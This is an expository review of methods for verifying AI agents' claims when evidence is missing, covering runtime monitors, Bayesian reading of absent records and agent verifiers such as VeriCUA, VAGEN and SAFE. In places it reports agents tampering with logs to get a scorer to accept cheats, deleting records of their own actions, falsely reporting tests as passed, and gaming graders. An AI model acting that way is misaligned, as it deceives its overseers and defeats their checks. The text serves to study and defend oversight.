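The methods so far treat each record as a fixed list of true-or-false facts. Rules such as "everyone who guarantees a loan has an account" apply to any number of people, and no finite record is enough to check them all. Belle and Juba extend the implicit method to these first-order logic rules. They use the fact that people named in neither the background rules nor the question are interchangeable. In one of their examples, the rules mention Charles and the question is whether Logan is a graduate student, so the solver needs to consider only Charles, Logan and one arbitrary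 other person.

Their method answers questions about named individuals, but it can't confirm that a rule holds for everybody in an unlimited population, because a finite record can't show this. Ge and Juba handle such questions by accepting rules without visible counterexamples, provided that failures are visible often enough. In their example, the background rules say that squirrels live in trees and eat nuts. The observed scenes are consistent with "tree-dwellers are grey" but contradict "nut-eaters are grey". The algorithm therefore uses the rule about tree-dwellers to prove that squirrels are grey, and shows which premise came from the data.

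Here, a rule's validity depends on the proportion of whole scenes in which it has no exceptions. "All squirrels are grey" is 0.9-valid if at least 90% of forests contain no squirrel of another colour. If each squirrel independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being another colour, a forest of 1,000 squirrels has only a 37% chance of having no exceptions. For forests of that size, a rule that is true of 99.9% of squirrels would therefore be only 0.37-valid.

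The search can also require a lot of data. The sample size grows with N^(s−1), where N is the number of distinct basic statements in the background rules and s is the number of intermediate results that a checker of the proof must hold in memory. For N = 20, s = 3, ε = 0.02 and η = 0.5, the formula gives about 120,000 records before multiplying by an unspecified constant factor.

### Measurements with a margin of error

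A sensor may give an imprecise value instead of a blank. *Learning Implicitly with Noisy Data in Linear Arithmetic* (Rader, Mocanu and colleagues, 2021) represents each reading as an interval that contains the true value. A missing reading becomes an interval without limits. A formula is witnessed as true if it holds for every value the intervals allow.

One of their examples is a fitness watch that calculates

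stress = heart rate − 5 × (blood oxygen − 90)

and warns the wearer when stress exceeds 50. With a heart rate of 92 and oxygen at 99%, stress is 47, so there is no warning. Suppose the oxygen reading is missing. The background rules say that oxygen is between 90% and 100%, so the last term can subtract at most 50. Any heart rate above 100 therefore settles the question without the oxygen reading.

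In the example, two of three readings prove that stress is above 50. The watch allows a failure rate of 0.4, so it accepts the conclusion. But three readings are far too few for a useful guarantee, because Juba's formula gives a margin of about 0.71 at 95% confidence.

Rader and colleagues also wrote the first working version of the method and tested it on linear programs, which are problems of optimizing a quantity under linear constraints. They compared it with IncaLP, a program that first learns the constraints explicitly. On a pollution problem with noisy data, IncaLP found no usable set of constraints in 30 of 120 runs at the lower noise level and 71 of 120 at the higher one. With 1% of the examples wrongly labelled, it failed in 82 runs.

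When IncaLP did find constraints in the noisy runs, its estimates were closer to the true minimum than the implicit method's. But they were nearly always below it, so no real plan could have achieved them. The implicit method gave more cautious values that were always achievable, which is probably the better kind of error for a verifier.

These intervals still have to contain the true value. Rader and colleagues chose intervals that cover about 95% of the added noise, and accordingly allowed the method a 5% failure rate. A wrong entry in an ordinary record is harder to deal with. If the shop marks a late payment as on time, the record counts as settling the rule, and the basic theory provides no way to detect the mistake.

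### From the population to one customer

The guarantee also requires the shop's records to be independent random draws from the population that the new customer belongs to. Even a large and complete database can fail this requirement, because the shop has payment records only for people it gave credit to. If its staff used to turn down anyone who seemed risky, and the agent now approves everyone who meets the rule, the old records will overstate how many of the new customers pay. The agent also mustn't choose the records, because it could leave out cases where the rule failed.

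A poor rule can also have high validity, because "if A and B then C" counts as true whenever A or B is false. Suppose 1,000 complete records show 20 failures, so the rule is 0.98-valid in the sample. If only 50 of those customers had both an old account and a job, the rule failed for 20 of the 50 customers it applied to, or 40%. The verifier should therefore also check the failure rate among customers who meet the conditions.

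Even a low failure rate among customers with an old account and a job may not apply to the customer at the counter. If most of those who failed to pay had recently taken out another loan, and she took one out last week, the group's average is the wrong figure to use for her. The records can support the general rule, but the verifier still has to check whether anything known about her makes her an exception.

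## What verdict to give when the evidence is absent

Suppose a shop refuses credit to anyone who owes more than $500 in total. A customer already owes the shop $300. Her bank must report its loans to a shared register, which shows no loans to her. Either the bank has lent her nothing, or it lent her $300 last week and its report got lost.

Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, prove that no verifier can handle every case like this. They study monitors that collect reports from several sources and have to say by a deadline whether anyone has broken a rule. An adversary can delay or block the reports but can't forge them. In their terms, a monitor is

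- *sound* if it never gives an all-clear after a violation and never reports a violation that didn't happen;
- *decisive* if it never answers "unknown";
- *available* if it answers by every deadline.

Soundness here is stricter than the usual definition because it also rules out false alarms. If proving a violation requires reports from at least two sources, no monitor can have all three properties.

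The proof compares two possible histories. In one, the bank makes the loan and the adversary blocks its report. In the other, the bank makes no loan. In both, the monitor sees a $300 debt to the shop and no report from the bank, so it has to give the same answer at the deadline. An all-clear is wrong if the bank made the loan, and an alarm is wrong if it didn't.

No monitor can tell the two histories apart, because the message that distinguishes them never arrives. A monitor that must never give a wrong verdict and always answer on time therefore needs a third verdict, "unknown". It could meet both requirements by always answering "unknown", so Kekatos and colleagues also require the right verdict within a bounded time whenever no evidence is missing.

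The limit rests on three assumptions, and it can lift when one of them fails:

- **The evidence has to travel.** If a single ledger held both loans, a monitor at that ledger could decide.
- **Reports can take any length of time.** If every report arrived within an hour, an hour's silence would mean that there was no loan.
- **The monitor has a deadline.** Without one it can wait, although waiting helps only if the report eventually arrives.

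### Showing that nothing is missing

If the bank numbers its reports, the monitor can detect some missing reports. For example, if report 7 arrives without report 6, the monitor can infer that report 6 exists. But numbering alone doesn't reveal the loss of the latest report, because there is no later report to show the gap.

So the bank also sends a short summary at regular intervals, listing the time and the highest report number it has used. If the noon summary lists 7 and the monitor holds reports 1 to 7, the bank made no other loan before noon. If the summary doesn't arrive, the monitor answers "unknown". Its verdicts cover only the period up to the last complete summary, so the verdict "within the limit as of noon" remains correct even if the bank's next report is lost.

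Kekatos and colleagues prove that a monitor can't soundly give an all-clear for a period in which a relevant source sent nothing at all. Each source therefore has to send at least one message per period. They tested this on the monitoring software of a four-robot surveillance swarm, using simulated messages and deliberate faults. Each robot sent 364 bytes per period, including a 24-byte summary. The monitor gave false all-clears at 25 of 72 checks when the robots left out the summary and at none of 69 when they included it, though it returned "unknown" at 26 of those 69. When the robots kept the summary but sent only half of their event reports, the monitor returned "unknown" every time.

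The source of each report has to assign its sequence number. In another test, a relay computer assigned the numbers, and the researchers destroyed it along with the reports it hadn't yet forwarded. Its replacement started a new sequence, so the monitor detected no gap and the loss stayed hidden for the rest of the mission. The robots could resend the lost reports only if they had kept copies until the monitor itself confirmed receipt.

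A source may also stop reporting because it is no longer part of the system. From outside, a bank that has closed looks the same as a bank with a broken connection. When the monitor treated silent robots as having left, it gave 24 false all-clears. When it treated them all as still members, it left 27 checks unresolved even though the robots' departures had already settled them. Both problems disappeared once departures went into the same numbered stream as other reports.

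### When a missing record counts as evidence

Most business records have no such numbering, but a verifier can still learn from a missing record if it knows how often records get made. Suppose the shop's login system records 95% of genuine identity checks. It also has an entry in 2% of cases where nobody did a check, perhaps because somebody filed it under the wrong customer. Before looking, the shop gives the agent's claim a 90% chance of being true.

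Of 1,000 such claims, 900 are true and 100 are false. Among the true ones, 45 have no entry. Among the false ones, 98 have no entry. That makes 143 claims without an entry, of which 45 are true, or about 31%. In general, if p is the initial probability, t the chance that a true step leaves a record and f the chance that a false one does, then

P(true, given no record) = p(1 − t) / [p(1 − t) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

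The returns desk keeps poorer records. Suppose it records only 30% of its inspections, with the same 2% rate of stray entries. If the claim that someone inspected the kettle starts with a probability of 90%, a missing entry lowers that to only about 87%.

| Source | Share of true steps it records | Belief after finding a record | Belief after finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login system | 95% | 99.8% | 31% |
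| Returns desk | 30% | 99.3% | 87% |

These rates have to fit the case. If the login system was down that afternoon, even a genuine identity check would have left no entry, and belief that the check happened should stay at 90%. The verifier can test for an outage by looking for other customers' entries from the same hour. A poor search also weakens the inference. If the search finds only 80% of the entries that exist, belief in the identity check falls to 69% instead of 31%.

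### When the agent controls the record

The calculation assumes that the agent's goals don't affect how records are created. If the agent can write to the login log, it can add an entry for a check that never happened. Once false claims have entries as often as true ones, the presence or absence of an entry should not change the shop's belief in a claim.

An agent can also benefit from deleting records. Suppose it claims that it sent no customer data outside the company, and the network log normally catches 95% of such transfers. With the same 90% starting point and 2% rate of stray entries, an empty log raises belief in the claim to 99.4%. If the agent always deletes the entries for its own transfers, an empty log leaves belief at about 90%.

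This has already been a problem in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the incident (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to Greenblatt's summary of the findings (2026), the agents spent days trying to make the test's scorer accept cheats, including by tampering with logs. When such agents can edit the logs, the absence of anything suspicious in them is only weak evidence that the agents behaved properly.

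Numbering and summaries don't solve this problem, because an agent that hides an action can also leave it out of the count. Kekatos and colleagues assume that their sources report honestly, and note that detecting a source that under-reports its own activity requires an independent witness. That could be a log on the receiving network for a data transfer, or the recycling company's intake form for the kettle.

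### Six ways to respond

The shop still has to do something about the kettle. Its options differ mainly in who bears the cost.

| Response | In the refund case | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Refuse the refund | Honest customers lose money because the shop kept poor records |
| Accept provisionally | Give store credit that the shop can cancel within 30 days | The shop must track and undo whatever relied on the step |
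| Abstain | Leave the claim open | The customer waits, and somebody still has to decide |
| Inspect further | Look for courier photographs or warehouse entries | Time and computing, perhaps for nothing |
| Demand a record | Pay no future refund without a signed inspection | Every refund takes longer, and this kettle is already gone |
| Ask an expert | Have a returns specialist judge from the customer's description | A fee, and the specialist may only be guessing |

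Provisional acceptance suits actions that the shop can reverse. It is no use for a bank transfer to someone who then disappears.

Asking an agent for a record can produce evidence even if the agent doesn't supply one. If the agent could easily have supplied an inspection form and didn't, that counts heavily against its claim. The form's absence counts for much less if a flood destroyed the forms.

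A system that allows abstention also needs a rule for what happens next. If the shop pays every undecided claim after a week, an agent can get a bad payment through by hiding the evidence. If the shop refuses every undecided claim, anyone who can block its records can stop honest refunds. An adversary can keep blocking evidence in this way, since Kekatos and colleagues' monitor makes no further progress while someone jams one of its sources.

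### When to accept and when to refer

A simple rule compares expected costs. Let p be the probability that a step is true, L the loss from accepting it if it is false, and r the cost of referring it to an expert who is always right. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, so the verifier should accept when

(1 − p)L < r, or equivalently p > 1 − r/L.

If a wrong refund costs the shop $40 and a referral costs $6, the threshold is 85%. The unrecorded inspection, at 87%, has an expected loss of $5.38, so accepting it is slightly cheaper than referring it. The unrecorded identity check, at 31%, has an expected loss of about $27, so the shop should refer it. For a $40,000 payment with the same referral cost, the threshold would be 99.985%.

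If refusing a valid refund costs the shop $30 in lost business, rejecting has an expected cost of 30p dollars, which is less than the $6 referral when p is below 20%. The shop should reject below 20%, refer between 20% and 85%, and accept above 85%. If a referral costs more than about $17, it is never the cheapest option.

Experts also make mistakes. If the expert lets through one false claim in ten, a referral prevents only 90% of the loss, and the threshold for accepting a claim falls to about 83%.

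The shop should apply the rule to the whole justification. Suppose the inspection is 87% likely, and the identity check and the purchase date are each 98% likely, independently. The probability that all three hold is about 84%, which is below the original 85% threshold, so the shop should refer the refund even though it would have accepted each step separately.

The hard part is estimating p. A shop that accepts uninspected kettles because most past claims were honest may soon attract more dishonest ones.

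### Inspecting until the budget runs out

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, describe a verifier for agents that operate phone and desktop software. It starts after the agent has finished:

1. It looks through the application and the files the agent left, then writes a list of requirements for the task.
2. It chooses a check, such as reading a file, querying a database or taking a screenshot, and uses the result to choose the next one.
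3. It stops when it has settled every mandatory requirement or used up its inspection budget.
4. Fixed rules turn the findings into a verdict.

VeriCUA marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown. When it has access to the machine, one supporting reading from a lasting source, such as a file or database, is enough for "met". "Unmet" requires two refutations from separate checks. The agent's own message that it has finished can't establish anything, and a file search that finds nothing is only weak evidence. The run succeeds if all mandatory requirements are met and fails if any is unmet. Otherwise VeriCUA abstains.

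In one case, a user asked for one video, but the agent recorded three clips and reported success. Two simpler verifiers passed the run. VeriCUA checked the phone's media store, found all three clips and rejected the run.

The table compares VeriCUA with the stronger of two simpler verifiers. This simpler verifier is a program that a model writes once for each task, and it always gives a verdict. Accuracy is the rate of agreement with each benchmark's official checker.

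| Tasks | VeriCUA abstained | Accuracy when it decided | Accuracy with abstentions counted as failures | Accuracy of the model-written program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone apps (AndroidWorld) | 18% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 82.4% |
| Desktop software (OSWorld) | 22% | 88.7% | 79.5% | 75.9% |
| Scientific software (ScienceBoard) | 30% | 91.6% | 86.4% | 76.9% |

VeriCUA also passed fewer failed runs. On ScienceBoard, it wrongly passed 5.4% of them, compared with 21.7% for the model-written program.

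Neither of VeriCUA's accuracy figures allows an entirely fair comparison. The figure for decided runs leaves out the cases that were hardest for VeriCUA, while the other verifier had to judge every case. The combined figure counts an abstention as correct whenever the run failed. Only 23.7% of the ScienceBoard runs succeeded, so a verifier that always abstained would score 76.3% there, almost as much as the model-written program. Judging by the OSWorld figures, about half of the runs on which VeriCUA abstained had succeeded, so treating those abstentions as failures would be correct only about half the time.

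Some official labels are also wrong. Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 apparent false passes on OSWorld to mistakes by the official checker.

VeriCUA abstained much less often when it could inspect more than the phone's screen. With the screen alone, it reached a verdict on 45% of the AndroidWorld runs. With access to files and databases as well, it reached a verdict on 82%, and the number of false passes stayed at three. So for most of the runs it had left undecided, the evidence existed outside the screen.

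In one set of AndroidWorld runs, a verification used about 39,200 tokens and took 97 seconds, compared with 16,200 tokens and 60 seconds for the model-written program. Repeating the verification helped if VeriCUA handled disagreement carefully. On a set of harder AndroidWorld cases, the researchers combined several verifications by keeping any definite verdict and abstaining when two definite verdicts conflicted. This method wrongly failed two successful runs, while a majority vote that counted abstentions as failures wrongly failed about 20.

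VeriCUA doesn't use its third verdict when it has only a recording of the run. If the recording doesn't settle the task, VeriCUA uses a quick judgment that a model made before the inspection began. This happened for 23% of recorded web tasks. The individual requirements stay marked as unknown, but someone who reads only the final verdict can't tell that it was a guess.

### Asking the system directly

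Sometimes one more query is enough to get the missing evidence. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to turn on "Do Not Disturb" on an Ubuntu computer. The agent opens the notification panel and clicks the switch, but the panel closes before a screenshot can show the result. The agent then reports success.

The verifier, VAGEN, starts with the evidence that takes the least effort to get, which is the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. It then looks at earlier screenshots, and queries the computer only if those don't settle the matter. Here, the screenshot before the click shows the switch off and the one after it shows only the desktop, so VAGEN checks the live system. It sees a notification on the screen, opens the panel and finds the switch still off. It confirms this with system commands and rejects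 the run.

Cui and colleagues tested VAGEN on 361 desktop tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both agent and verifier. The benchmark's own tests often rejected correct work, so people reviewed the runs marked as failures and corrected the labels. Against these corrected labels, VAGEN was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 84.7% for a judge that read the actions and screenshots without using the computer.

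Much of the extra accuracy came from live queries, but they also added many verification steps. Removing them lowered agreement with the benchmark's original tests from 83.1% to 78.5% and the average number of steps from 17.4 to 6.4.

VAGEN always gives a verdict of success or failure, with low, medium or high confidence. The researchers use the confidence level only to choose among several attempts at a task. A user could treat low confidence as an abstention, but would first have to measure how often low-confidence verdicts are right.

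Live inspection has its own risks. While checking "Do Not Disturb", VAGEN opened the wrong menu and had to close it. That did no harm, but a careless verifier could change the setting it was checking. VeriCUA reduces this risk by allowing only commands that read data, and it reads the clipboard last because doing so disturbs the screen. Live inspection also shows only the system's present state. If another program had switched "Do Not Disturb" off after the agent finished, the same query would have made it look as if the agent had failed.

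### Choosing which evidence to get

When several pieces of evidence are available and each takes effort to get, the verifier has to decide which are worth getting. The value of one piece can depend on which others the verifier has. If two photographs show the same crack in a kettle, the second adds nothing. But if one shows the crack and the other shows the serial number, the shop may need both to prove that this customer's kettle was damaged.

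Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveEvidence*, train a system to predict such effects for images. Let Q be how well the system can do its task with a given set of images, from 0 to 1. The interaction between images a and b is

Γ(a, b) = Q(a and b) − Q(a) − Q(b) + Q(neither).

If either of the two photographs of the same crack is enough by itself, and the task fails without one, Γ is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. If two photographs are useless separately but sufficient together, Γ is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1.

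At each point, the system can answer, abstain, or fetch either a small preview or full images. It calculates an upper limit on the value of each alternative and stops when none can beat its current choice by more than a set margin. It then saves a certificate that another program can check. The certificate proves only that the choice is close to the best according to the system's own learned score, which may be wrong.

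The researchers compared several policies on 128 test cases, using the same model to answer the questions.

| Policy | Task score | Image requests per case | Visual tokens per case | Cases answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No images | 0.687 | 0 | 0 | 84.4% |
| Always fetch images | 0.817 | 4.93 | 808,600 | 96.9% |
| Best other trained policy | 0.828 | 1.82 | 299,400 | 91.4% |
| ActiveEvidence | 0.842 | 1.74 | 286,500 | 92.2% |

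Always fetching images found 94.8% of the relevant evidence, compared with 87.3% for ActiveEvidence, but scored lower, perhaps because the extra images distracted the model. ActiveEvidence's lead over the other trained policy is small for a test of this size. Training it also takes more resources than it saves until it has handled 580 to 1,290 queries, so it would not suit a shop with a few disputed kettles a month.

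### False reports and missing motives

A verifier can have conclusive evidence on one question and none on another. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines an *honesty bug* as an explicit claim that conflicts with the model's own judgment at the time, in a setting that requires it to report faithfully.

In one example, an agent runs a set of software tests, one fails, and the agent reports that all passed. The log proves the report is false, but the agent may have misread the result. If the agent wrote "One test failed" in its recorded reasoning just before the report and didn't change its mind, the verifier has evidence of dishonesty. Without that reasoning, the report is still false, but the verdict on honesty is inconclusive.

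Xiao and colleagues accept only the original reasoning as direct evidence, not a summary or a later explanation. Asking the model afterwards what it believed may help, but its beliefs may have changed since. Even the original reasoning may leave out what mattered. They cite a report by the AI company Cohere in which a model tried to upload data to an outside server, although its reasoning described answering without any tools.

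Their paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. One of its warnings applies to any verifier with a third verdict. If developers change a model so that its reasoning is harder to see, a test may find fewer honesty bugs even though the model is no more honest. Suppose a test of 100 reports finds 10 bugs and leaves 20 reports inconclusive. After an update, it finds 5 bugs and leaves 60 inconclusive. The number of bugs has halved, but the rate among the reports the test could judge stays at 12.5%.

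## How these checks compare with other ways of verifying reasoning

A shop could assess its refund agent without looking up evidence by comparing the agent's decisions with known right answers, training a model to grade the agent's reasoning steps, or using another model as a judge. These methods differ from checks against outside evidence in what they examine, the resources they need, what they guarantee and how they handle missing facts.

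### Checking only the final answer

Comparing an answer with a known right one takes almost no effort, but it reveals little about the reasoning. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives an example in which a model has to find 15% of 80. The model multiplies 80 by 0.2 instead of 0.15, then writes that the product is 12. The product is actually 16, so the two mistakes cancel and the answer is right.

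To find out how common this is, Advani collected 10,734 solutions from three small models. Three language models graded every step as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0), and each step received the majority grade. A solution counted as flawed if its average grade was below 0.8. The table shows how many of the correct answers had flawed reasoning.

| Questions | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
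|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 45.8% | 47.0% | 61.4% |
| School mathematics | 44.3% | 59.2% | 62.7% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 60.5% | 59.4% | 83.8% |
| Average | 50.2% | 55.2% | 69.3% |

These percentages depend heavily on how "flawed" is defined. An argument with one wrong step in four averages 0.75 and counts as flawed, but one with a single wrong step in ten averages 0.9 and doesn't, even if the rest of the argument depends on that step. The graders also disagreed fairly often, with a kappa of 0.657 on a sample of 500 steps. Larger and newer models may do better.

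Advani also tested two remedies on the same kinds of questions. Giving the models correct reference material raised the average grade by 0.23 to 0.93 standard deviations on mathematics and fact-combining questions, but made almost no difference on science questions. Asking the models to criticise or verify their own reasoning usually lowered the grade. The reference material was always relevant, so an ordinary search would probably help less.

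Answer-only checking also needs an answer key, which a shop can write for test cases but not for a new customer whose kettle nobody has inspected.

### Training a model to grade steps

Developers train a *process reward model* to score each step of a chain of reasoning. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) cites two early results. Uesato and colleagues found in 2022 that feedback on individual steps makes reasoning more accurate, and Lightman and colleagues later found that it works better than feedback on final answers alone. Developers now use these models to choose among finished solutions, guide the search for a solution and train other models.

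Training a grader to judge reasoning steps usually requires people to label the steps, which is expensive. Training it on final answers is cheaper, but Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025) point out in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* that the grader then learns which steps help reach the right answer. It may reward a helpful step that is false, such as "80 × 0.2 = 12".

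One method uses the right answer to infer which reasoning steps are true. It starts by guessing whether each step is true or false, then changes one of these labels at a time. A language model estimates how probable the labels and the right answer are together. The method keeps every change that raises this probability and occasionally one that lowers it.

With Qwen-8B, this method correctly labelled an average of 94.5% of steps in artificial logic problems, compared with 69.2% for the best method that only prompted the same model to judge the steps. In school mathematics, the figures were 75.1% and 69.5%. Kim and colleagues then used the labels to train a grader that no longer needs the answer.

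### How much labelled data a grader needs

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, calculate how many examples are enough for a guarantee. They start with a set H of candidate verifiers, one of which is always right. Each example is a chain of reasoning with a label that marks the first false step, if there is one. The learner picks any candidate that agrees with all the labels. If it has

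m = (1/ε) · (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

random examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the verifier it picks will err on at most a fraction ε of new chains from the same source.

The proof uses the spot-check formula. A candidate that errs on more than a fraction ε of chains agrees with all m labels with probability less than (1 − ε)^m. The term ln |H| accounts for the risk that at least one of many bad candidates matches every label by chance. With about a million candidates (2^20) and both ε and δ at 0.05, the formula gives 338 examples, and squaring the number of candidates raises this only to 615.

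A large language model has far more possible settings. One with eight billion 16-bit parameters has 2^(128 billion), for which the formula gives about 1.8 trillion examples. Developers train useful graders on far fewer examples, but this guarantee doesn't cover those graders.

### Errors that a model finds by trying

The guarantee also fails when a model can respond to the grader's verdicts. If the grader rejects step 3, the model can keep rewriting that step until it passes. The new chains don't come from the same source as the training examples, so ε doesn't limit the error rate on them.

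Suppose one in 1,000 ordinary refund justifications cites an inspection number that doesn't exist, and the grader accepts every such justification. The grader's overall error rate could still be well below 1%. But an agent rewarded for every accepted refund might learn to cite a made-up number each time, and the grader would then be wrong each time.

The 2025 paper therefore sets a stricter goal. The verifier must reject every false chain, however unusual, on all but a fraction ε of problems. The same formula is enough if each problem has only a few correct solutions and the training data contain all of them. The verifier then rejects any reasoning that departs from those solutions, so it would also reject valid reasoning missing from the data.

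Many problems have too many correct solutions to list. If the learner is given only one random correct solution per problem, the number of examples it needs can grow in proportion to the number of candidate verifiers, |H|. In the worst case, each candidate rejects a different small group of chains, and each example rules out only one candidate. With a million candidates and 250,000 examples, a learner that must accept at least half of the correct chains has at least a one in three chance of also accepting false ones.

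Some sets of candidates are much easier to learn. Suppose a chain is correct if it uses only permitted axioms, and the learner has to find out which of n axioms are permitted. There are 2^n candidates, but the number of examples the learner needs grows only in proportion to n.

*Verify to Amplify* drops the assumption of random examples. The verifier may receive any sequence of reasoning chains, including chains from a model that reacts to its verdicts. After each chain, an expert reveals the first false step. A verifier that follows the majority of the remaining candidates in H makes at most log₂ |H| mistakes, because each mistake rules out at least half of them.

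That majority rule can accept false steps while it is learning. A stricter verifier accepts fewer, but may reject many more correct ones. For 2^20 candidates, the paper's bound gives these limits on the total number of mistakes:

| False steps the verifier may accept | Upper limit on all mistakes |
|---|---|
| None | 1,048,575 |
| 1 | 1,447 |
| 2 | 184 |
| Any number | 20 |

Some sets of candidates force as many mistakes as the first limit allows. In the paper's example, allowing one wrong acceptance reduces the total to one mistake.

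A verifier of this kind can greatly improve a weak model. If a model gets each of 20 steps right half the time, it completes the chain about once in a million attempts. If a perfect verifier checks each step and the model retries those it rejects, the model needs about 40 single-step attempts in total. A learned verifier will sometimes accept a false step, and Balcan and colleagues show that the rate of wrong solutions depends mainly on these false acceptances.

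Both papers assume that the problem and the earlier steps determine whether a step is right. That assumption works for algebra, but not for a customer's claim that a kettle is undamaged. Two customers could submit identical justifications, one for an intact kettle and one for a cracked one, and a grader given only the text would have to give both the same verdict.

### Judging from the supplied text

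A language model prompted to act as a judge has the same problem. You et al. write its verdict as J(x, C), where x is the work under review and C is the supplied context, such as a rubric or part of a log. The *closed-world limit* is that x and C may not contain the evidence needed for the verdict.

The missing evidence may be the state of a system, such as a row in a database, or a fact that the judge never learned, such as a change in the recommended dose of a drug. Without this evidence, the judge has to rely on its existing beliefs and may penalise a valid approach that it doesn't know. A more capable judge may know more about drugs, but it still can't tell which of two kettles is cracked if the text describes them identically.

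Agent-as-a-Verifier outperformed a judge that used the same model but ran nothing, which suggests that gathering evidence helps. But You et al. found uneven gains when they compared five evidence-gathering judges on three benchmarks focused on preferences between responses. There may be little for a judge to look up when the question is which of two replies people would prefer.

### Checking each step against documents

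A judge can do better if it is given the evidence and checks one claim at a time. *SAFE* (2026) applies this approach to multi-hop questions, which require facts from several documents. For example, to answer "Where was the director of this film born?", a model has to find the director and then the director's birthplace.

SAFE requires the model to write each step as two entities and the relation between them, such as "film, directed by, person". A separate verifier checks whether the supplied passages support the step before the model continues. If they don't, the verifier explains the problem and suggests a correction, and the model can retry up to three times.

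The researchers first had to find training questions whose reasoning the documents supported. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, extracted facts from the passages and looked for a connected path to the answer. It found none for 3% to 14% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. The researchers acknowledge that this process can mislabel questions, so some of these may be extraction failures. But when they added 5,300 of the rejected items to the verifier's training data, average accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points. They believe these items taught the verifier to approve unsupported steps.

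One experiment compared three methods on 3,000 questions, using five models to generate the answers. Without verification, average accuracy was 76.7%. When the models checked their own steps, it fell to 75.2%. With SAFE's verifier, each model reached roughly 84% to 86%.

The comparison doesn't show that a separate verifier is better in itself, because SAFE's verifier was trained on about 11,500 examples and the self-checking models had no such training. The model gpt-oss-120b filtered the questions, helped create the training data and graded the answers, so its mistakes could affect all three. However, the share of answers that exactly matched the official wording also rose, from 52.4% to 61.5%.

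In a further test, the researchers removed one necessary passage from each question. They trained the verifier to recognise missing evidence and write a search query. Accuracy rose from 44.9% with the incomplete passages to 85.8% after the search. The search could find the missing passage because it was in the searchable collection.

### Turning the reasoning into a structured trace

When a step contains arithmetic or an exact condition, a program can check it more reliably than a model can. Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, separate these steps from the rest:

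1. One model reads only the problem and lists its facts, assumptions and constraints.
2. Another model translates the reasoning into a simple formal language. Each step is an assumption, a calculation, a deduction or a conclusion, and names the earlier steps it uses.
3. A program checks these references, redoes the calculations and tests any constraint with an exact formula.
4. A model judges the remaining constraints and deductions, and whether the conclusion follows.
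5. If anything fails, the original model receives the location of the error and tries again.

On a small set of school mathematics problems from ProcessBench, the verifier accepted 9.7% of faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of correct ones. Zhong and colleagues don't say how many solutions they tested. At these rates, the share of rejections that are mistaken depends on how often the agent is right. If 900 of 1,000 solutions are correct, the verifier accepts about 10 of the 100 faulty ones and rejects the other 90, but it also rejects about 103 correct ones, so more than half of its rejections are mistakes.

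The researchers also replaced the mechanical checks with a model's judgement and ran both versions on the same benchmarks. The table shows how often the final answer or plan was right after any corrections.

| Task | With mechanical checks | Model judgements only |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (30 problems) | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Robot planning, small grids | 98% | 99% |
| Robot planning, medium grids | 91% | 84% |
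| Robot planning, large grids | 82% | 77% |
| Family relationships in stories | 69.4% | 67.9% |

The two versions differed by only two problems in mathematics. The mechanical version solved 271 of the 300 planning tasks, and the other solved 260. The small difference on family relationships makes sense, because a program could check fewer than 3% of the calculation steps in those problems.

VeryTrace can miss an unsupported assumption when a fact is missing. Its first model can't see the reasoning, which should stop it from leaving out a constraint that the reasoning breaks. But the second model's published instructions are to add any further assumptions it finds in the reasoning. A refund agent could write "assume the kettle is undamaged", and the system would check only whether this was consistent with the problem. If no inspection were on record, nothing would contradict the assumption.

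### Formal and interactive proof

A proof assistant such as Lean gives a much stronger guarantee. It accepts an argument only if every step follows from the stated premises by fixed logical rules, so nobody has to estimate an error rate or trust the person or model that wrote the proof.

Checking a proof can be far easier than finding one. The 2025 paper on learned verifiers gives the example of a logical formula that is satisfied by exactly one combination of true and false values. A program can quickly test a proposed combination, but computer scientists believe no fast method can find the correct one for every such formula.

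The main drawback is the work of stating the claim exactly and writing the full proof. Zhong and colleagues consider this impractical for many problems with conditions stated in ordinary language. The proof also doesn't catch a mistake in the statement itself, such as the one in FormalJudge's formula that allowed a traveller to check in a day late.

Formal proof makes missing facts visible. A proof assistant could prove that a refund is due if the customer passed the identity check, the kettle is undamaged and the other conditions hold. If nobody has inspected the kettle, "the kettle is undamaged" remains an explicit, unproved premise, and a person still has to decide whether to accept it.

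Interactive proofs can let a verifier check a claim without reading a long proof, but the claim must be stated in exact mathematical terms. Debate extends this approach to claims that a human judges, provided that one of the two debating models is honest.

### Reading the model's private reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning privately before they answer, and developers can search it for signs of deception. Such a search may help show whether a model's stated reason was its real one, but it can't verify a fact about the outside world, such as whether a kettle has a crack. OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in September 2026, meaning that a model's written reasoning had become less useful for detecting misbehavior.

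### The methods side by side

None of the experiments described here compared a trained step grader, a formal proof and a check against system records on the same justifications. The table therefore compares what the methods are designed to do and doesn't rank their accuracy.

| Method | What it checks | Main cost | Guarantee | When a fact is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | Whether the answer matches a known one | An answer key | None for the steps | Doesn't notice |
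| Trained step grader | Whether each step looks right in context | Labelled examples | Low average error on chains like the training data, under the theory's assumptions | Guesses |
| Model judge | The supplied text | One or more model calls | None | Guesses |
| Steps against documents | Whether passages support each step | Training, plus a model call per step | None | Can search for more |
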